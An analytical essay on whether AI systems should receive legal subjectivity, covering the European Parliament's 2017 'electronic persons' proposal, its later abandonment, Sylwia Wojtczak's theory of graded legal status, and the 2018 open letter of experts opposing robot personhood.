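# Sylwia Wojtczak on legal subjectivity for artificial intelligence, and the case against electronic persons

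## The European proposal for electronic persons and what became of it

Sylwia Wojtczak, a legal scholar at the University of Lodz in Poland, expects the law to give artificial intelligence (AI) some legal standing of its own sooner or later. *Endowing Artificial Intelligence with legal subjectivity* (Wojtczak, 2021) calls this course "inescapable" despite its dangers. *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Subjectivity* (Księżak and Wojtczak, 2023) describes a status that need not resemble that of a human being or a company. It would cover only those activities in which an AI system's social role justifies it.

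The proposal that made the subject famous came in February 2017, when the European Parliament asked the European Commission, which drafts the EU's laws, to consider a special legal status for the most advanced robots. Parliament called the robots that would have this status "electronic persons."

### What a legal person is

A legal person is anything to which the law assigns rights, duties or legal powers. A seller has a right to payment, and a careless driver has a duty to pay for the damage. A power is the ability to change one's legal position by one's own act, such as signing a contract. Lawyers also speak of "legal subjectivity", and Wojtczak uses the two terms interchangeably. Human beings are "natural persons", while companies, foundations and similar bodies are "juristic persons". A company can own a warehouse, sue a supplier and go bankrupt in its own name. When it goes bankrupt,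 its shareholders normally lose only the money they put in.

An entity can hold rights that it cannot exercise itself. A newborn can inherit a house but cannot sell it, so a guardian has to act for the child. A company likewise acts only through the people who run it.

Wojtczak gives examples from Polish civil law of entities that fall between person and thing. Besides human beings and full juristic persons such as the State Treasury, Polish law recognises organisations that have legal capacity without being juristic persons. Under the Polish Animal Protection Act of 1997, animals are neither things nor persons, but they are entitled to respect, protection and care.

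A legal person need not be a person in the moral sense, meaning a being whose interests matter for its own sake. A company is a legal person, but it feels nothing, and nobody thinks that winding one up resembles killing someone. A moral person can also be denied legal personhood, as slaves were under Roman law, which treated them as property. So proving that software has no feelings would not settle whether a legislature could make it a legal person, and a statute that made it one would not be evidence that it has feelings.

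### The resolution of 16 February 2017

The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) covers drones, care homes and surgical robots, but the part about legal status arose from concern about compensation. As the members described the law, a victim could recover from a manufacturer, operator, owner or user if the cause of the harm could be traced to that person, who could also have foreseen and avoided the harm. Strict liability, which requires no fault, applied in some cases. The EU's 1985 product liability directive helped only victims who could prove the damage, a defect in the product and the causal link between the two.

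In recital AB, one of the statements of reasons that precede the operative text, Parliament argued that the more autonomous robots are, the less anyone can regard them as simple tools in the hands of a maker or user, and asked whether the ordinary liability rules were sufficient. It answered in recital AF that these rules "will not suffice" where a robot takes autonomous decisions, because they would not identify the party who has to pay. It gave a further reason in recital AI, which is that a robot that learns from its own experience will behave in ways nobody could foresee. Parliament defined autonomy as the ability to take decisions and carry them out without outside control. It called this ability purely technological and made no claim here about robot minds.

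Paragraph 59 lists six solutions for the Commission to explore when assessing the impact of future legislation. Five concern insurance, compensation, liability and registration. Producers or owners of certain robots might have to buy insurance, as car owners do. A compensation fund might cover damage that the insurance did not. One fund might serve all smart robots, or each category might have its own, with contributions paid once or throughout the robot's life. Manufacturers, programmers, owners and users who paid into the fund, or who jointly took out insurance, might have limited liability in return. A registration number would link each robot to its fund in a public EU register, where anyone dealing with the robot could look up who had contributed and the limits of the fund's liability for property damage. Paragraph 2 had already called for an EU-wide registration system for advanced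 robots.

The sixth solution, in paragraph 59(f), is to create a specific legal status of electronic person "in the long run", so that "at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots" would be responsible for making good any damage they cause. Parliament added that the status might also apply where robots make autonomous decisions or deal independently with third parties, which would extend it to contracts as well as accidents.

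A robot that owes compensation needs assets to pay it from, but paragraph 59(f) contains nothing about where they would come from. The compensation fund is the obvious candidate, but the text does not link the fund to electronic personality, and the insurance, the fund and the register would all work just as well if the robot remained a piece of property. The proposal was also mainly about physical robots. Paragraph 1 lists "at least a minor physical support" among the characteristics of a smart robot, so a program that negotiates contracts from a data centre fits the definition badly, although recital AG describes machines that do this kind of bargaining.

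In paragraph 56, Parliament stated that "at least at the present stage" responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot. It also suggested that a trainer's share of responsibility should grow with the length of the robot's training and the robot's capacity to learn.

Parliament's proposals were not binding, because Parliament cannot draft EU legislation itself and can only ask the Commission for a proposal. The Commission could decline as long as it gave its reasons (EU Reporter, *Robots and artificial intelligence MEPs call for EU-wide liability rules*, 2017).

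### How close the vote was

Published accounts give different results for the vote. The European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics*, a summary in its legislative database, gives 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions. The trade bulletin Agence Europe's *European Parliament rejects idea of basic universal income* gives 396 to 123, with 85 abstentions. The roll-call record in the European Parliament's *Protokół posiedzenia w dniu 16 lutego 2017 r* (2017), the Polish edition of the official minutes, confirms the second count for the vote on the whole text and lists the names on each side. The figure of 451 belongs to a separate vote on whether to keep the term "strictly" in a recital about strict liability, and was evidently copied into the summary by mistake.

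The same minutes record two identical amendments to delete paragraph 59(f), one from a group of members and one from the Eurosceptic EFDD group. They failed by 313 votes to 285, with 20 abstentions, so fifteen members changing sides would have removed the electronic person from the resolution. Parliament voted by a wider margin, 433 to 170, to keep the passage in recital AC about whether robots need a new legal category. Members also voted separately to keep the words "at least at the present stage" in paragraph 56.

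Even so, Mady Delvaux of Luxembourg, the rapporteur who had steered the text through Parliament, was unhappy with the outcome. Agence Europe reported her complaint that a right-wing coalition had refused an open debate. The most prominent loss was a passage on basic income, not the proposal for electronic persons.

### The objections and Parliament's reversal

The first official rejection came within four months, when the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), which represents employers, trade unions and other civil groups and advises the EU's institutions, adopted an opinion on AI on 31 May 2017. The opinion, whose Polish title is *Sztuczna inteligencja* (2017), passed by 159 votes to 3, with 14 abstentions. It opposed any form of legal status for robots or AI, mainly because of moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear the cost. Liability law makes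 manufacturers careful because they pay for their mistakes, and a manufacturer that could shift liability to its robot would have less reason to take care. The objection covered both the development and the use of AI, and the EESC (2019) restated it in a position paper.

The moral hazard argument is sound only if the maker escapes liability, and paragraph 59(f) does not provide for that. A legislature could make the robot liable and keep the manufacturer liable too. The argument applies more strongly to paragraph 59(c), which proposes limited liability for those who contribute to a fund, but that proposal could be adopted without creating electronic persons.

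The Committee also rejected the comparison with companies that defenders of robot personhood often draw. The Committee said the comparison was misplaced because a natural person is always ultimately responsible behind a company's limited liability. This is too strong as a claim about who pays, because companies fail every day with debts that no human being has to cover, and limited liability exists to allow this. The argument is stronger as one about control. Human beings decide what a company does, and a court can often hold them to account for their own part in a wrong, but there might be nobody in that position if a robot chose its own actions.

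COMECE, which represents the Catholic bishops' conferences in the EU, welcomed the debate but voiced concern about paragraph 59(f) in particular. In April 2018 experts in robotics and AI called the plan "nonsensical and non-pragmatic" in an open letter to the Commission (Cuddy, 2018, *Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU*). In 2019 a Commission expert group on liability and new technologies concluded that autonomous systems did not need legal personality for liability purposes. The group thought that the law can generally attribute the risks behind the harm these systems cause to existing persons, and that where it cannot, new rules aimed at individuals would be better than a new kind of legal person.

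Parliament changed position on 20 October 2020, in two resolutions. In the first, on civil liability for AI, it accepted that AI systems might technically cause harm, but observed that the harm nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with them. It therefore considered it unnecessary to give the systems legal personality. This directly answered the concern in recital AF of 2017 that no responsible party could be found. In place of an electronic person, Parliament proposed strict liability for the operators of high-risk systems, with compulsory insurance, an idea it kept from the earlier proposal. In the second resolution, on intellectual property, Parliament considered it inappropriate to give AI technologies legal personality, noting that this could harm the incentives of human creators.

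### The position in late 2026

No EU law gives an AI system legal status. The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, adopted in 2024, places duties on those who develop, supply and use the systems. The AI liability directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022 and abandoned in 2025, would likewise have dealt with claims against people and companies.

Several US state legislatures have gone further and ruled the idea out. A 2022 Idaho statute bars AI, "environmental elements", nonhuman animals and inanimate objects from receiving personhood. North Dakota wrote a similar exclusion into its statutory definition of "person" in 2023. A 2024 Utah law forbids any governmental entity to grant or recognise legal personhood for AI, land, bodies of water, plants or the weather. These lists suggest that the legislators were thinking at least as much about campaigns for the rights of rivers and lakes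 as about software. House Bill 469, introduced in Ohio in 2025, deals specifically with AI. It would declare AI systems nonsentient, deny them legal personhood, and prevent them from marrying, owning property or serving as company directors.

Official interest in granting AI legal personality has been faint but has not vanished. In 2025 the Law Commission of England and Wales, the public body that recommends law reforms, published a discussion paper on AI and the law. The Commission described legal personality for some AI systems as a radical option that might merit thought as the systems grow more autonomous, but made no recommendation. Academic lawyers have also continued to study the question. In *Legal Personhood for AI*, Dešić (2025) revisited the 2017 request and asked whether such a status is necessary or dangerous.

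Little legislation so far supports Wojtczak's prediction that AI will inevitably receive legal status. The journal that published her article received the manuscript on 18 October 2020, two days before Parliament dropped the idea of electronic personhood, and most legislatures that have since addressed AI personhood by name have forbidden it. But she sets no date for her prediction, and later legislatures can repeal ordinary statutes like those of Idaho and Utah. If "subjectivity of some kind" is enough, a law that let a trading program hold a deposit in its own name, and do nothing else, might fulfil the prediction. Such a loose prediction is less informative, because almost no number of refusals would disprove it.

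The word "inescapable" is harder to defend. Palka (2025) starts from the thesis that legal subjectivity for AI is only a matter of legislative decision. If that is right, AI will acquire a legal status when some legislature sees a use for one. The European Parliament examined the most obvious use, compensating accident victims, and decided that operators and insurers could do that. To call the outcome inescapable, one has to show either that such alternatives will eventually fail or that legislators will have a reason to act other than compensation.

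## Wojtczak's argument for a graded legal subjectivity

Wojtczak expects AI to gain legal status because she thinks that the law gives standing to whatever has a recognised place in social life, and that AI is acquiring such a place. Her argument has little to do with compensating accident victims. She first made it in her 2021 article. In *Toward a Conceptual Network for the Private Law of Artificial Intelligence*, Księżak and Wojtczak (2023) repeated most of it with some additions, and worked out what the status might look like in contract and copyright law.

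### A status made of separate parts

Wojtczak starts from the idea that legal subjectivity comes in degrees. A lawmaker can give an entity few or many rights, and can later add a duty or withdraw a power. Human rights are the exception, since on the prevailing view nobody can take them away. As evidence, Wojtczak cites the range of intermediate statuses in Polish law. For example, between its founding agreement and its registration, a new Polish company is a "company in organisation", which can already acquire rights, take on debts and sue in its own name. Registration then makes it a full juristic person.

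She takes her theory from Visa Kurki, a legal philosopher at the University of Helsinki. Kurki's bundle theory, published in 2019, treats legal personhood as a cluster of separate but connected elements. Lawyers have usually held the simpler view that anything with a legal right or duty is a legal person. In *Legal Personhood* (2023), Kurki objects that this view does not account well for intermediate cases. Slaves in the American South, for example, were property, yet courts could try them for crimes, and they could appeal their convictions.

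An infant has the passive elements of the bundle. The law protects her life and body, she can own property, nobody can own her, and a representative can sue in her name. An adult normally also has the active elements, which are the power to make contracts unaided and responsibility for crimes and other wrongs. An entity can lack some of the elements and still be a legal person, and the border between persons and everything else is blurred.

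Wojtczak accepts the "general spirit" of Kurki's theory but not every detail. Kurki distinguishes a legal subject, which holds at least one right or duty, from a legal person, which holds many, while Wojtczak treats the two terms as synonyms. In Kurki's vocabulary, an AI system with one or two rights would be a legal subject but probably not a legal person, so her prediction is less startling than the phrase "legal personhood for AI" suggests. Kurki applied the theory to AI in *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences*, a chapter of his 2019 book, but took no side on whether AI should be a legal person.

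Wojtczak also holds that lawmakers and judges confer legal subjectivity rather than discover it. Here she follows the English legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, who argued in 1949 that some legal statements ascribe a status rather than describe a fact. A judge who pronounces a defendant guilty changes the defendant's legal position, and a statute that makes something a legal subject does the same. Hart thought that we define such concepts by their exceptions rather than by necessary and sufficient conditions. If that is right, examining an AI system's inner workings could not show that it already is a legal subject, or that it can never become one.

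### Why likeness to humans is the wrong test

Writers on the subject tend to compare AI with either animals or companies. Wojtczak thinks both comparisons assume a single ladder with human beings at the top. Companies come just below, because they have no feelings but do have the collective reason of the people in them. Today's AI is next, with imperfect reason and no feelings, and animals are at the bottom because they feel but supposedly do not reason. An entity's place on the ladder determines how much legal standing it may have. On this view, AI could only borrow its legal status from companies or animals, and that status would rise as AI improved until it equalled ours. In copyright debates, for instance, commentators have cited the case of Naruto, a macaque that took a photograph of itself, to argue that AI cannot be an author. Wojtczak replies that animals are a separate kind of being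 and not poor copies of humans, whereas engineers try to make AI imitate people at their best.

This part of her argument has drawn the clearest direct response. Mocanu (2022), in *Gradient Legal Personhood for AI Systems*, quotes her description of the ladder and agrees that analogies with animals or companies presuppose it. Mocanu suggests a broad category of legal subjects that includes both persons and "nonpersonal subjects", and expects AI's social role and our relationships with it to decide the question in practice. Other direct replies to Wojtczak are scarce, and the most relevant objections come from scholars who were responding to other work.

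An entity's degree of legal subjectivity usually depends on sentience, meaning the capacity to feel, and reason. Wojtczak argues that neither is necessary for legal standing. A person in a coma remains a legal subject, and New Zealand has recognised the Whanganui River as one. The coma patient is the better example because, as she notes, Māori culture regards certain rivers as sentient and rational, so recognition of the river may have reflected a belief that it had both qualities. Her Polish example also counts against her claim. The statute that protects animals describes them as able to feel pain, so sentience seems to be the reason for their legal status, though it may not be a condition of every legal status.

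She also denies that sentience and reason are sufficient, arguing that lawyers would have to search forever for the exact amount required. This argument is weak, because even if the minimum is unclear, there can be clear cases well above it.

Her better point is that nobody can observe another mind, and that psychiatrists often disagree about the sanity of the same defendant. Księżak and Wojtczak support it with a thought experiment from the philosopher David Chalmers, who imagined a "zombie" that matches a human being molecule for molecule and behaves identically, but has no conscious experience. No court could tell a zombie from anyone else, so legal systems would have to treat zombies as subjects. Księżak and Wojtczak conclude that the law would also have to accept robots that behaved the same way, citing the philosopher Robert Kirk, who sees no reason why the material should matter.

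The thought experiment shows that a court could not apply a consciousness test to a perfect imitation, but not that consciousness is irrelevant. A flawless forgery of a banknote is still a forgery, even though a shopkeeper will accept it. The argument also does not apply to existing AI systems, since anyone can point to the physical differences between a chatbot and a brain and ask whether they matter.

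### Presence in social life

Wojtczak argues that the true criterion of legal standing is presence in social life. She treats law as a social enterprise, citing Ludwig Wittgenstein's observation that a person's right hand cannot give money to the left. Presence can be wholly passive, because other people's relationships can depend on someone who does nothing. She writes that if her brother fell into a coma and society stopped counting him as existing, the woman he had married would no longer be his wife or Wojtczak's sister-in-law.

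Presence depends in turn on social-relational value, the value an entity has through its effect on relations between members of society. A fine painting can be valuable without affecting those relations. Wojtczak expects legal recognition to follow naturally when people value a participant for its own sake. If they value it only as a means, its legal standing depends on how useful it is and in what way. Roman society valued citizens for their own sake and slaves as means. Wojtczak counts even the slaves as legal subjects of a narrow kind, and Kurki notes that they could own property with their master's permission. Companies have little or no intrinsic value and owe their standing to their usefulness. Some hardly involve individuals, such as a partnership whose only partners are other companies.

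The criterion resembles an idea raised in 2017 by UNESCO's commission on the ethics of science and technology, that the moral status of robots could be based on their relationships with people. Księżak and Wojtczak reject that version because it concerns moral status, and they want to settle only the legal question. They fear that raising the moral status of robots could change how people see that of humans.

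Wojtczak insists that social presence and value come first and legal status follows. Companies fit this order badly. Księżak and Wojtczak acknowledge that a company is not fully present in social life until it is registered, which is also what makes it a juristic person. A shell company that has never traded has the same legal personality as a railway company. Wojtczak could answer that the criterion applies to companies as a kind of institution, and that the usefulness of this institution persuaded legislators to offer personality to each new company. But then a particular AI system would not need a social role of its own either, as long as systems of its kind had one.

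### Whether AI is present

Wojtczak wrote in 2021 that AI would soon participate in social life, even if it did not yet. She argued that a calculator has a function, but a system that talks to people in their own language can influence their decisions and even their personalities, which is closer to having a role. On her account, this role does not depend on autonomy. The most autonomous car is only a means of travel, while a closely supervised chatbot may lead someone to sign a contract or to abandon the idea of suicide. The European Parliament's 2017 resolution, by contrast, made autonomy the reason for considering a new legal status.

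Wojtczak cites as evidence of social value that Western societies let machines keep older people and autistic children company. She says that an adult who treated a teddy bear as a living friend would worry people, but that attachment to an AI system doesn't. The contrast is weaker than she suggests. Nobody objects when a hospital gives a frightened child a teddy bear, yet the comfort it provides doesn't make it a member of society.

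It is also unclear which entity is present. The brother in a coma is one identifiable man, but a companion app may run the same model for millions of users, give each a different character, and replace the model overnight. The social role might belong to the model, the app or the character, and a legislature could not tell from the criterion alone which of them to recognise.

Kostenko, Bieliakov and colleagues (2023), in *"Legal personality" of artificial intelligence*, would deny that any of them qualifies. Their article, which mainly discusses Ukrainian scholarship, appeared in the same journal as Wojtczak's and starts from a similar premise, that a subject of law must first have a place in the social system. They think human beings acquire this place through socialisation, which forms their will and consciousness, and that machine learning is a different process. By this standard, a chatbot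 that advises millions of people is still a tool. But the standard conflicts with existing law, which treats newborns and companies as subjects even though a newborn has not been through socialisation and a company has no consciousness.

### What the status would look like

Księżak and Wojtczak want the legal subjectivity of AI to be "punctual, contextual", applying only at particular points. The same system could be a legal subject in one relationship and an object in another at the same time. They see no need for the word "person". Legislators could grant the necessary capacities without naming the arrangement, or choose a label that stresses usefulness, which might calm opponents whose objections are ideological.

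The scheme centres on a public register, in which Księżak and Wojtczak would require an entry for every AI system in use. The European Commission's 2021 proposal required registration only for systems it classed as high-risk. The entry would state the system's purpose, technology and risks. A system's power to perform legal acts could range from none to broad, and any power it had would begin at registration and be limited to what the entry allowed. Each system would identify itself with a symbol, so that anyone dealing with it could look up what it may do and who is liable for it.

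A publisher might own an image generator that is registered to design posters and license them on the publisher's behalf. If the generator licenses a poster to a theatre, the licence is valid because the generator's register entry covers it. If the generator then orders ten tonnes of paper, that contract is void, although a company that acts outside its registered business usually remains bound by its contracts. The theatre can rely on the register unless someone proves a serious fault, such as hacking, in which case the licence is also void. If the publisher had never registered the generator, all the generator's contracts would be void, and Księżak and Wojtczak would have the system physically eliminated.

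Księżak and Wojtczak would have copyright law recognise the generator as the legal author of the poster, with its own right to have the work carry its name. The publisher could exercise this right as owner, and would have reason to, since a generator with a good reputation earns higher licence fees. Related rights, such as the right to the integrity of the work, would go to whoever created the generator.

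They treat the money separately and offer legislators three options. The first is to tax creative AI in the same way as other AI. The second is to impose a levy on AI works, or on those who profit from them, and give the proceeds to human artists. The third is to let a foundation own some or all of the economic rights and use the income to subsidise human work. Under any of these, the publisher could still sell the generator as it would a printing press.

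The right of authorship adds little in this example. The generator cannot enjoy it, and a rule requiring truthful labels on AI works would give the public the same information. Księżak and Wojtczak concede that their three options make the question of AI authorship "almost indifferent from a legal point of view". They still prefer to name the AI as author because this accords with the facts, a reason that fits poorly with Hart's idea that a legal status does not describe facts.

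The practical case for giving AI systems the power to make contracts is stronger. High-frequency trading systems already make deals faster than any human can supervise, and Księżak and Wojtczak argue that treating each deal as the user's own decision "flies in the face of the facts". Kostenko and colleagues object to this kind of split status because civil law treats its subjects as equals, and a capacity that varies from system to system would make them unequal. Księżak and Wojtczak think equality applies only between the two sides of a particular transaction. They add that the law already allows justified exceptions, such as those between consumers and businesses.

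### From social fact to legal duty

Even if AI has a social role, concluding that the law ought to recognise it takes a further premise, such as that the law should give standing to whatever society already treats as a participant. In a footnote, Wojtczak mentions the naturalistic fallacy, roughly the mistake of deriving values from facts alone, and denies that she means her social facts as a basis for duties. Księżak and Wojtczak likewise say they are not interested in who deserves legal status, and promise only to describe how lawyers use the concept and what this suggests about the future. Yet both texts have a section on whether AI "should" have legal subjectivity, and the answer in each is largely an explanation of how to make it safe and useful.

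As a forecast, Wojtczak's argument gives legislators a reason to act besides compensation, but they could also respond to AI's social role by regulating the companies behind it or protecting the people who use it. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a chapter on AI and legal personality, is more cautious. It concludes that most legal systems could grant AI personality but none has to, and that all should refrain for now. Like Wojtczak, Ehrett (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, expects some form of recognition to come eventually. But he thinks lawyers could build the case by analogy with existing law, the method she rejects.

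Another problem with the argument as a recommendation is that its criterion is very broad. A novel or a newspaper horoscope can also change someone's decisions through language. Wojtczak excludes dolls and stones because societies such as Poland and Italy do not accept them as participants, so qualifying depends on social acceptance, and a system's legal prospects depend partly on how attached people become to it. A company that sells AI companions can design them to encourage attachment. *From Slaves to Synths?* gives a warning that applies here, that legal personality built on "anthropomorphic projection", the habit of seeing human qualities in things, would rest on illusion.

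Social acceptance is an even worse guide to the legal status of human beings. Wojtczak observes that societies which practised infanticide did not count the dead newborns as heirs or as part of the family tree. This may be accurate history, but as a standard it would mean that those children had no claim to legal protection. She can avoid that result in two ways. She accepts that lawmakers have no power over human rights, and she concedes that being human is enough for legal subjectivity, though she finds this unhelpful as a theory.

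The concession is sensible, but it means that presence in social life is a test only for nonhumans. Wojtczak would also let lawmakers grant AI only those rights, duties and powers that are acceptable, useful and safe. Any particular right then has to be justified by its practical effects, which Palka also thinks legislators should look at.

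## The 2018 open letter and its three models of legal status

Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois, wrote the best-known protest against electronic persons. She belonged to the ethics committee of the CNRS, the French national research centre, and had published a 1,232-page treatise on the law and ethics of civilian robots in early 2017. In *Robotics and AI Open Letter to the European Commission*, Nevejans (2018) asked colleagues to sign because the Commission was drafting its first strategy on AI and robotics, and she feared it might include legal personality for autonomous robots. She modelled her letter on an open letter by Elon Musk.

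The letter is dated 5 April 2018, and early coverage such as TechSPARK's *Bristol AI experts say rights for robots could be dangerous for humanity* (2018) gives 156 signatories. The technology site Gizmodo reported that they came from 14 countries and included Noel Sharkey, a professor of AI and robotics, and Raja Chatila, a former president of the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society. The list stayed open and had 220 names when UP' Magazine's *Is there any legal liability for robots?* carried the full text. RENFORCE Blog's *Legal Status of Robots* (2018) gives 257 as of 8 June. Księżak and Wojtczak give 285 and date all of these signatures to April 2018, but some appear to have been added later, since the June count was lower.

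The Irish Times' *Robotics experts tell EU to stop relying on science fiction* lists Jean-Claude Juncker, then the Commission's president, among the addressees. The signatories asked the Commission to take its time and to consider the psychological and social effects of robots as well as the economic and legal ones. They wanted EU rules to put the protection of users and third parties first and to give the industry a workable framework for growth. They did not explain how accident victims should be compensated, which was the problem Parliament had set out to solve.

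The Commission published its approach to AI on 25 April 2018. Pagallo (2018), in *Apples, oranges, robots*, a legal analysis of the dispute, remarks that the Commission's document does not mention electronic personhood. The open letter came only twenty days earlier, so the Commission may well have decided to leave the idea out before the letter arrived.

Księżak and Wojtczak report the letter in one sentence and describe its objections as similar to those of the EESC, the EU advisory committee that had warned of moral hazard. The similarity is only partial, since the signatories do not mention moral hazard and agree with the EESC mainly in rejecting the comparison with companies. The book does not answer the letter point by point, and Wojtczak's 2021 article does not mention it. The replies considered here therefore come from her theory, but she has not directed them at the letter.

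### The technical argument

The signatories thought Parliament wanted electronic persons because it wrongly believed that nobody could prove liability for damage caused by self-learning robots. Without giving examples, they blamed this belief on an "overvaluation of the actual capabilities" of advanced robots, a superficial understanding of unpredictability and self-learning, and a view of robots distorted by science fiction and sensational news.

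Even so, the signatories had a point, because unpredictable behaviour does not make liability impossible to prove. Kate Darling, a robot ethics expert who was not involved in the letter, told Gizmodo that a cat also makes autonomous decisions, but nobody holds it legally responsible. If a cat damages a neighbour's sofa, the neighbour can still find out who owns the cat.

The criticism about capabilities was weaker. Parliament had proposed the status for "the long run" and wanted humans to remain responsible in the meantime, so the limits of the robots of 2018 hardly answered the proposal. The criticism is even weaker now, and anyone drafting the letter in late 2026 would have to leave out the sentence about overvaluation. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) describes AI systems as more autonomous and unpredictable than ever, and points to agentic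 systems, which can plan and act towards a goal with little or no human oversight.

The conclusion about liability has held up better. An AI agent that works without supervision still runs on somebody's account and usually follows somebody's instructions. Its autonomy makes it harder to show that this person was careless or could have foreseen the harm, but a legislature can address that through strict liability, as Parliament proposed in 2020. The case would be harder if nobody could identify the operator, but even then, making the agent itself liable would help the victim only if the agent had money.

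Greater autonomy does little to support Wojtczak's argument directly, because she relies on AI's presence in social life and holds that autonomy is not the most important consideration. It may support her argument indirectly, since she expects people to value AI more as its growing abilities let it interact with them more closely. But an agent that repairs software overnight may be far more autonomous than a companion app and much less present in anyone's life. The rise of such agents supports Parliament's old argument, that nobody can regard autonomous machines as simple tools, more than hers.

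Some opponents base their case on features that AI would keep however capable it became. Bryson (2026), in *Legal personality for artefacts breaks justice and democracy*, objects that people can manufacture AI and quickly copy it.

### Robots as natural persons

The legal argument works by elimination. The signatories take three existing kinds of legal status and find each of them unsuitable for a robot.

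The letter's signatories wrote that a robot whose legal status derived from that of a natural person would hold human rights, including rights to dignity, integrity, pay and citizenship. They thought this would contradict the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and the European Convention on Human Rights.

James Hughes, a sociologist at the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, called this reasoning circular in an interview with Gizmodo. He agreed that current robots have no moral standing, but objected that the signatories were ruling out rights for any future robot on the ground that human rights belong to humans. He added that if they meant a robot's rights might conflict with people's rights, the same is true of all rights. This last reply is inadequate because factories can turn out robots by the million. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute warned in the same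 article that mass production calls for great care over things like voting rights.

Wojtczak's theory allows a simpler answer, because a graded status need not include any human rights. A legislature could let a program hold a bank account without giving it dignity or citizenship. Companies are already legal persons without a full set of rights. Pagallo notes that most EU companies have no privacy or political rights of their own. Parliament had not asked for robots to have human rights either, so this part of the letter argues against a proposal that was not in paragraph 59(f).

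The signatories' worry makes more sense if it is about where a limited status might lead. In a later chapter, Księżak and Wojtczak discuss possible personal interests of AI, including existence, identity and reputation, which are close to the dignity and integrity on the signatories' list. A graded status lets legislators stop before recognizing such interests, but it does not guarantee that they will.

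### Companies and trusts

The signatories rejected the company model because it presupposes "human persons behind the legal person to represent and direct it", and they said a robot has none.

This objection is hard to reconcile with the signatories' technical argument. If the robots of 2018 were much less independent than Parliament imagined, then people were directing them, and the company model had the humans it requires. The signatories probably meant that a robot independent enough to qualify for the status would have nobody to direct it. On that reading, the objection has grown stronger as AI agents have begun to work with less supervision, though the same change has undermined the technical argument.

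Wojtczak argues that even a company doesn't need people behind it. Some jurists regard an organisation's members as the "human substratum" on which its legal personality rests. Wojtczak accepts this as an explanation but not as a necessary condition. She imagines a legal person that needs no board or staff because its founding document lays down everything it will ever do. Under a standing order, its bank sends a sum to a chosen cause once a year until the money runs out. Księżak and Wojtczak add a version that runs as a smart contract, a program that carries out an agreement automatically on a blockchain. They also think that some organisations may one day hand their management over to AI.

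The example is not enough to refute the signatories' argument. They were arguing about law, where logical possibility counts for little, and Wojtczak herself calls such an entity "very impractical and hence legally not possible". A fund that makes one payment a year also never has to decide anything. The people behind a company matter most when it faces an unforeseen situation, or when it has done harm and someone has to answer for it, and an AI agent would often be in that position.

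A better reply would be that a legislature can designate the humans the signatories say are missing. The law already provides guardians to act for newborns, and the public register that Księżak and Wojtczak propose would name whoever is liable for each AI system. Such a scheme would meet the signatories' condition, so there would be no need to refute it.

The last model is the trust, in which a trustee holds and manages property for someone else's benefit. The signatories also mention its French and German counterparts, the *fiducie* and the *Treuhand*. They object that trusts are extremely complex, require specialist skills and would not settle who is liable, and that the robot would still need a human trustee as a last resort.

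The letter's signatories rejected the company model because a robot has no human behind it, and the trust model because it would put a human behind the robot. These objections are consistent if they mean that robot personality is unworkable without a human to manage the robot's affairs, and redundant with one, since the law can hold that human responsible. Wojtczak's argument about the human substratum does not answer this point, because the scheme in the book also keeps humans in the background. She would have to argue that the status serves some other purpose, such as making a program's contracts valid.

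### A status outside the three models

Even if all three objections succeed, they do not establish the signatories' conclusion. The signatories declared legal personality for a robot inappropriate "whatever the legal status model", in the English wording that *Tool or Colleague?* quotes, but they had examined only existing models. The digital-rights group Homo Digitalis, which signed the letter, describes the claim more narrowly, as one about legal personality based on existing law. Księżak and Wojtczak propose a status modelled on neither humans nor companies and limited to particular activities, so rejecting the existing models does not rule it out. Because the status would be new, legislators would have to settle many questions that company law answered long ago, such as who pays a registered program's debts after its owner deletes it.

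At least one signatory had narrower reasons for signing than those in the letter. In a post on the RENFORCE Blog, the signatory described deciding to sign after a seminar at Utrecht University on 28 May 2018. One speaker had questioned whether the EU had the power to give robots legal personality, and others had argued that it was still possible to trace the human involvement in what a robot does.

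The signatory also doubted that anyone could define an autonomous decision. The Game of Life, a mathematical game in which cells on a grid live or die by simple rules, might count as taking decisions, and any robot that somebody built is subject to outside influence. The signatory added that responsibility and damage are bound up with human values and feelings and are hard to transfer to a machine. The final complaint, however, was that Parliament should have studied the matter much more thoroughly and drafted paragraph 59(f) more cautiously. Someone who holds that view could still accept a well-designed status later, so the number of signatures may overstate how many people rejected the idea on principle. Wojtczak does not need to define autonomy, because her criterion does not use it.

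### Agents and persons

Pagallo, who teaches law in Turin, calls the signatories' list of models incomplete. Scholars had also proposed registers of artificial agents, insurance policies, and a modern version of the Roman *peculium*, money or property that the head of a household granted to a slave or a son. He argues that these arrangements could make robots accountable in business without making them persons.

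His main complaint is that people on both sides confuse legal persons with accountable agents. An accountable agent can create rights and obligations, often on someone else's behalf, without being a person. Roman slaves did business this way although the law regarded them as things, and the European Union operated for almost two decades before it had legal personality.

Pagallo finds four versions of the confusion. Some writers assume a robot must be a legal person before it can act as an agent, and he cannot tell whether Parliament was asking for personhood or agency. Others think robots that act as agents should be treated as persons, or that they should become persons the way companies do. Critics of robot personhood argue that robots cannot be persons because nobody could hold them accountable. He replies that children and rivers can be legal persons without being accountable in contracts.

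Pagallo agrees with the signatories that full legal personhood for the robots of his day made no sense. He also reads them as opposing any legal agency for robots on principle, but they object to legal personality and do not discuss whether a robot could act as somebody's agent. Pagallo regards that question as a matter for experiment, and cites the special zones that Japan set up for testing robots, including one at Tsukuba in 2011. In a companion article, *Vital, Sophia, and Co* (2018), he urges policymakers to consider new forms of accountability and liability for what robots do.

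Pagallo's distinction between agents and persons makes part of the disagreement between Wojtczak and the signatories look like a difference in terminology. Wojtczak counts Roman slaves as legal subjects of a narrow kind, while Pagallo calls the same people agents and not persons. A program that can make only the contracts its register entry allows would be a legal subject in her terms but perhaps only an accountable agent in his, and the letter does not rule that out. The dispute over the right of authorship that Księżak and Wojtczak would give to creative AI is substantive, however, because that right would belong to the AI itself.

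### The charge of ideology

Księżak and Wojtczak suggest that some people oppose legal subjectivity for AI for ideological reasons, often unknowingly. They name none of these people and offer no evidence. Cuddy reported that the signatories had already called Parliament's plan "ideological". Pagallo complains that the 2017 resolution made the whole debate ideological.

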